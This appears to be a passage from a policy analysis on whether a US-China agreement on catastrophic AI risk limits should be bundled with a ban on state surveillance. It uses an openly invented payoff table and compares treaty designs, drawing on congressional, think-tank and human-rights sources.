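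Members of Congress have pressed for human rights in China through other channels. Ten senators from both parties asked Trump to press Xi to release detained pastors and members of religious minorities. Jeff Merkley, one of the ten, also sponsored a resolution condemning China's intimidation of its critics abroad, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*. In August, lawmakers from both parties had asked the administration to bar Americans from supporting Chinese and Russian civilian intelligence and security agencies, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026). None of these reports describes the demands as a condition for AI talks.

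This is decent evidence about how Congress divides its attention, but weak evidence about a future vote. Seventeen senators are about a quarter of the 67 needed for a treaty if all 100 vote. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions Republican losses in the midterm elections, which may make Democrats' views count for more, but a treaty would still need votes from both parties. A senator who asks the president to open talks may also vote against the resulting treaty.

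### The case that a surveillance text would rescue the deal

The opposite argument is that adding surveillance could make a deal possible. Suppose the deal needs approval from somebody who would reject it if it ignored surveillance. If China would accept something weaker than a ban, such as a non-binding promise to respect privacy, and that would satisfy the reluctant approver, then including it would save a deal that would otherwise fail.

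The Human Rights Foundation, an American organisation that campaigns against authoritarian governments, comes closest to demanding that a deal address surveillance. In July 2026 it warned that AI guardrails "cannot come at the expense of ignoring" Chinese censorship, surveillance and repression (Human Rights Foundation, 2026). According to one of its press releases, it had also supported research on how China is using AI to transform its system of state control, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute published in December 2025.

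The foundation urged policymakers to be cautious about cooperation, but did not ask them to reject agreements that lack a surveillance ban. Wang, whose article it cited, thinks some cooperation on catastrophic risks is necessary. Because the foundation has no vote, its warning would matter most if legislators made a ban a condition of agreement, as Senator Jackson did with emigration in the 1970s. No legislator has publicly done so in the AI talks.

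The most prominent American objection came from David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, who said of Chinese commitments that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press. Adding a surveillance ban would not address this objection, because it would be another Chinese promise that Americans would struggle to check.

An agreement may also not need a legislative vote. A president can issue a political statement without Congress, and the agreements reached so far look much more like political statements than treaties. The surveillance text is most likely to be needed for a treaty, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that a "grand bargain" or arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", in a report carried by The Straits Times.

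If a treaty had more parties, a different body might be reluctant to approve it. The European Parliament has to consent to most important treaties that the European Union joins, and its members could plausibly insist on surveillance provisions, since EU law already prohibits social scoring. But the United States and China could conclude an agreement between themselves without European consent.

### How weak could the text be?

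China has accepted general language on human rights and AI, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged AI's risks to human rights and privacy. In 2024 it co-sponsored an American-led UN resolution on AI, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. That year the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a warning that certain uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, and the digital-rights group Access Now welcomed it. China's 2025 plan for global AI governance also urges governments to protect personal privacy (Wang, 2026, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*).

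Wang also lists texts that China has turned down. It did not sign the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, and in the same month it refused to endorse a blueprint for military AI that dozens of countries supported. These refusals are not very strong evidence. China had no part in negotiating the European convention, and the United States also stayed out of a declaration on military AI from another summit in early 2026.

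A better reason for doubt is that the texts China has accepted did not single it out. In a bilateral agreement, a sentence about surveillance would look like a comment on China, even if it bound both countries equally. Beijing would probably want to balance that sentence with the language about sovereignty and national law from its own proposals.

That could make the text useless to the people it was supposed to satisfy. *Drawing the Line* (2026), a statement by the human-rights organisation Global Partners Digital, calls for enforceable prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring. It describes red lines as meant for harms that no safeguard can prevent, so a promise of better safeguards would not meet its demands. A campaigner might prefer a text that didn't mention surveillance to one that said each state may monitor its citizens according to its own laws, since Chinese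 officials could quote that wording in their defence.

Experts at a London meeting in December 2025 had similar worries. A think tank organised the meeting for 76 people from 16 countries, including officials and AI company employees. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, some feared that non-democratic governments would weaken standards for autonomous weapons, and many thought red lines would be symbolic without technical verification.

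Legislators may be easier to satisfy than campaigners, because some of them need only a sentence they can show to voters. But weakening the text to win Beijing's signature will usually lose some American supporters. The argument for pairing holds only if Beijing and the American supporters will accept the same wording.

### A worked example with four issues

The table below illustrates both arguments with invented numbers. The US government, China and the US legislature must all consent to each agreement. Having no agreement is worth 0 to each of them, and a package is worth the sum of its parts.

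| Agreement | US government | China | US legislature | Who refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk limits | +4 | +3 | −1 | Legislature |
| Binding surveillance ban | +2 | −6 | +3 | China |
| Weak surveillance text | +1 | −2 | +2 | China |
| Chip concession | −3 | +4 | −3 | US government and legislature |
| Limits + binding ban | +6 | −3 | +2 | China |
| Limits + weak text | +5 | +1 | +1 | Nobody |
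| Limits + binding ban + chips | +3 | +1 | −1 | Legislature |

The US legislature won't approve the catastrophic-risk limits by themselves. Adding a binding surveillance ban wins its approval, but then China won't sign. A chip concession brings China back, but the legislature dislikes the concession as much as it likes the ban, so it rejects the package again. The weak text is the only version that every party has a reason to sign.

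That result depends on the weak text in the table giving the legislature a surprisingly large share of the full ban's benefit, two-thirds, while imposing only a third of the loss on China. If the legislature recognized how weak the text was and valued it at only 0.5, the deal would fail. If the negotiators instead weakened the binding ban evenly, so that everyone's gain or loss from it shrank in proportion, they would have to keep more than a third of the ban to satisfy the legislature and less than half of it to satisfy China.

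The legislature's view of the limits matters even more. The letter from the 17 senators suggests that some legislators would welcome them, so suppose the legislature values the limits at +1 instead of −1. The limits then pass on their own. The package of limits, binding ban and chips also passes, but it leaves both governments worse off than the limits alone would, and the legislature no better off. The package gives the US government +3, China +1 and the legislature +1, compared with +4, +3 and +1 from the limits alone.

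A successful package is therefore poor evidence that pairing was wise. Even if negotiators agreed on a treaty that contained both the limits and the ban, everyone involved might have done at least as well without the ban and the chips.

With the legislature at +1, the parties would have to bargain hard over the weak text. Adding it to the limits gives the US government +5, China +1 and the legislature +3. Both American parties would like to include it, but China would prefer the limits alone. China might sign if it believed the Americans would otherwise walk away, but it could reasonably doubt that, because the US government would be risking limits it values at 4 for a text it values at 1.

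The US government may not want a surveillance ban. After a dispute over surveillance restrictions in Anthropic's contract, the White House ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, though a judge blocked that label in August, as Khalid recounts.

Suppose the binding ban is worth −5 to the US government and the legislature's value for the limits is −1 again. The limits and the ban together are then worth −1 to the US government and −3 to China, so both governments refuse. Adding the chip concession would get China to accept but lower the US government's payoff to −4. The weak text could still produce a deal as long as it cost the US government less than 4. In this version, an American legislator who demanded a binding ban would be demanding something her own president would reject even if Beijing agreed.

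This example is much simpler than real politics. It assumes that the legislature acts as one person and that no party misjudges another. It also gives no weight to Chinese citizens, who have no vote in the example and would be most affected by a ban.

### When a surveillance dispute threatens the limits

If the two were enforced jointly, the threat of losing the catastrophic-risk limits could in principle deter China from breaking the surveillance provisions, but the US government might have little reason to carry out that threat.

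Suppose the limits and the weak text have passed with the table's original values. A human-rights group then publishes evidence that a Chinese city is scoring its residents, and Beijing replies that the system only detects fraud. If the US government ends the agreement, its total falls from +5 to 0, whereas if it overlooks the breach, it still gets 4 from the limits. Beijing can work this out, so a US threat to end the agreement would not deter much.

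The legislature has the opposite incentive. It approved the agreement only because of the surveillance text. If that text isn't working, the remaining limits are worth −1 to the legislature, so it would do better to leave. It could refuse to pay for inspections even if the president wanted to continue. So if the text was necessary to win approval, a dispute over surveillance could also end the legislature's support for the limits.

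These disputes could be frequent because surveillance is hard to define. The same camera network may help police find a stolen car and follow a protester. Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that a dispute over the catastrophic-risk limits ends an agreement, and an independent 15 per cent chance that a dispute over surveillance does. The limits would last 50 years on average if they were enforced separately, but only about six if either dispute could end them.

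China could use joint enforcement too. If it no longer wanted the limits, it could accuse American police or intelligence agencies of mass surveillance and leave, using a clause the Americans had added to restrain China as a respectable excuse.

A narrower penalty would reduce this danger. The governments could agree to answer a surveillance breach only with measures that concern surveillance, such as restrictions on selling cameras or software to the agency responsible. The lawmakers who want to stop Americans from helping Chinese security agencies are already asking for something similar, which Washington could do without Beijing's consent. A narrower penalty would probably deter less than the loss of the whole agreement, but the threat would be more credible, and carrying it out would leave the catastrophic-risk limits in place.

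### One package or several agreements

The diplomat could put the two issues into one binding package, write parallel treaties, settle the catastrophic-risk limits first, or attach a non-binding annex on surveillance to those limits.

| Design | If China refuses the surveillance text | If China signs and then breaks it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One binding package | The limits fail too | The limits may end | Everything depends on the most disputed issue |
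| Parallel treaties | The limits can go ahead if Congress accepts them alone | The limits continue | China can ignore the surveillance treaty |
| Limits first, surveillance later | The limits are already in force | The limits continue | Surveillance may never return |
| Limits with a non-binding annex | The parties must reword or drop the annex | The limits continue in law, but may lose support in Congress | The annex may satisfy nobody |

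Combining a surveillance ban and catastrophic-risk limits in one binding package makes sense only if China would accept a real ban and Congress would reject anything less. The evidence for both is poor. The package would also give every ministry with an interest in surveillance a reason to oppose the catastrophic-risk limits. In a proposal he drafted with an AI model, the China analyst Bill Bishop argues that China's public-security and state-security ministries should join AI talks, because talks among civilian regulators alone could not deal with some of the gravest risks. If he is right, the agencies that the ban was meant to restrain would be in the talks and could oppose it there.

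Bishop favors a narrow agenda focused on dangers that threaten both countries and that neither can fully protect itself from alone, such as accidental nuclear escalation or a biological catastrophe. A surveillance ban does not fit this agenda, because Chinese leaders do not see their own surveillance as a danger to them.

Parallel treaties would let negotiators use the law and institutions that suit each subject. The Future Society reports that several experts at the London meeting preferred to apply the existing biological, chemical and nuclear weapons treaties to AI instead of negotiating new ones. Global Partners Digital similarly argues that surveillance red lines would merely apply existing human-rights law. That argument has less force against China, which has not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights.

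With the table's original values, parallel treaties would both fail because the legislature would reject the limits and China would reject the surveillance treaty. If the legislature valued the limits at +1, they would pass, and other countries could adopt the surveillance treaty without waiting for China. That treaty could restrain the governments that joined it, and perhaps the companies that sell them surveillance equipment, but it would not protect people in China.

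A non-binding annex is the closest real design to the weak text in the table. Legislators could point to it, and no government could use a breach of it as legal grounds for leaving the catastrophic-risk limits. Its supporters can cite Helsinki, where a promise without legal force gave dissidents a standard to quote. But those dissidents had to be able to organise and quote it. Wang describes how Xi's government has crushed independent organisations and imprisoned human-rights lawyers, so an annex might take much longer to have any effect in China, if it had any at all.

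Settling the limits first is attractive to anyone who thinks catastrophic risks are urgent. Governments could begin with even less, such as joint safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers which kinds of joint research would be least likely to reveal secrets or help a rival build more powerful systems. It suggests that shared safety protocols and methods of verifying AI commitments are good candidates. There is a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. Better verification could also answer part of Sacks's objection, which a text on surveillance cannot do.

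But a postponed issue may never return. With the original values, the legislature would lose 1 by approving the limits first, for a possible gain of 2 later, so it would do this only if it thought the weak text had more than an even chance of following. It should probably expect worse odds, because once China has the limits, China would lose 2 by accepting the text and gain nothing new. Three of the four Singapore issues never came back to the Doha Round after negotiators removed them in 2004. In arms control, by contrast, a treaty on strategic weapons did follow the one on intermediate-range missiles, but both superpowers wanted the second treaty.

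Delay could also make a ban harder to win. Wang argues that surveillance reinforces itself, because citizens who want to oppose it must find one another, communicate and act together, and the systems expose them at every step. A Chinese public that can still complain about facial recognition today may be less able to do so in ten years. However, delaying catastrophic-risk limits until Beijing conceded on surveillance would leave people in every country exposed to those risks, including the people the ban was meant to help.

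A fixed date for surveillance talks would oblige the governments to meet but not to agree. To give China a reason to agree, Washington would have to hold back a concession for those talks. In the table's terms, China would have to gain more than 2 from it, while the US government lost less than 1 and the legislature less than 2. Chips would not qualify, because both would lose 3. An equal role in writing AI standards might qualify, but Washington could not offer it again if it had already used it to win the catastrophic-risk limits.
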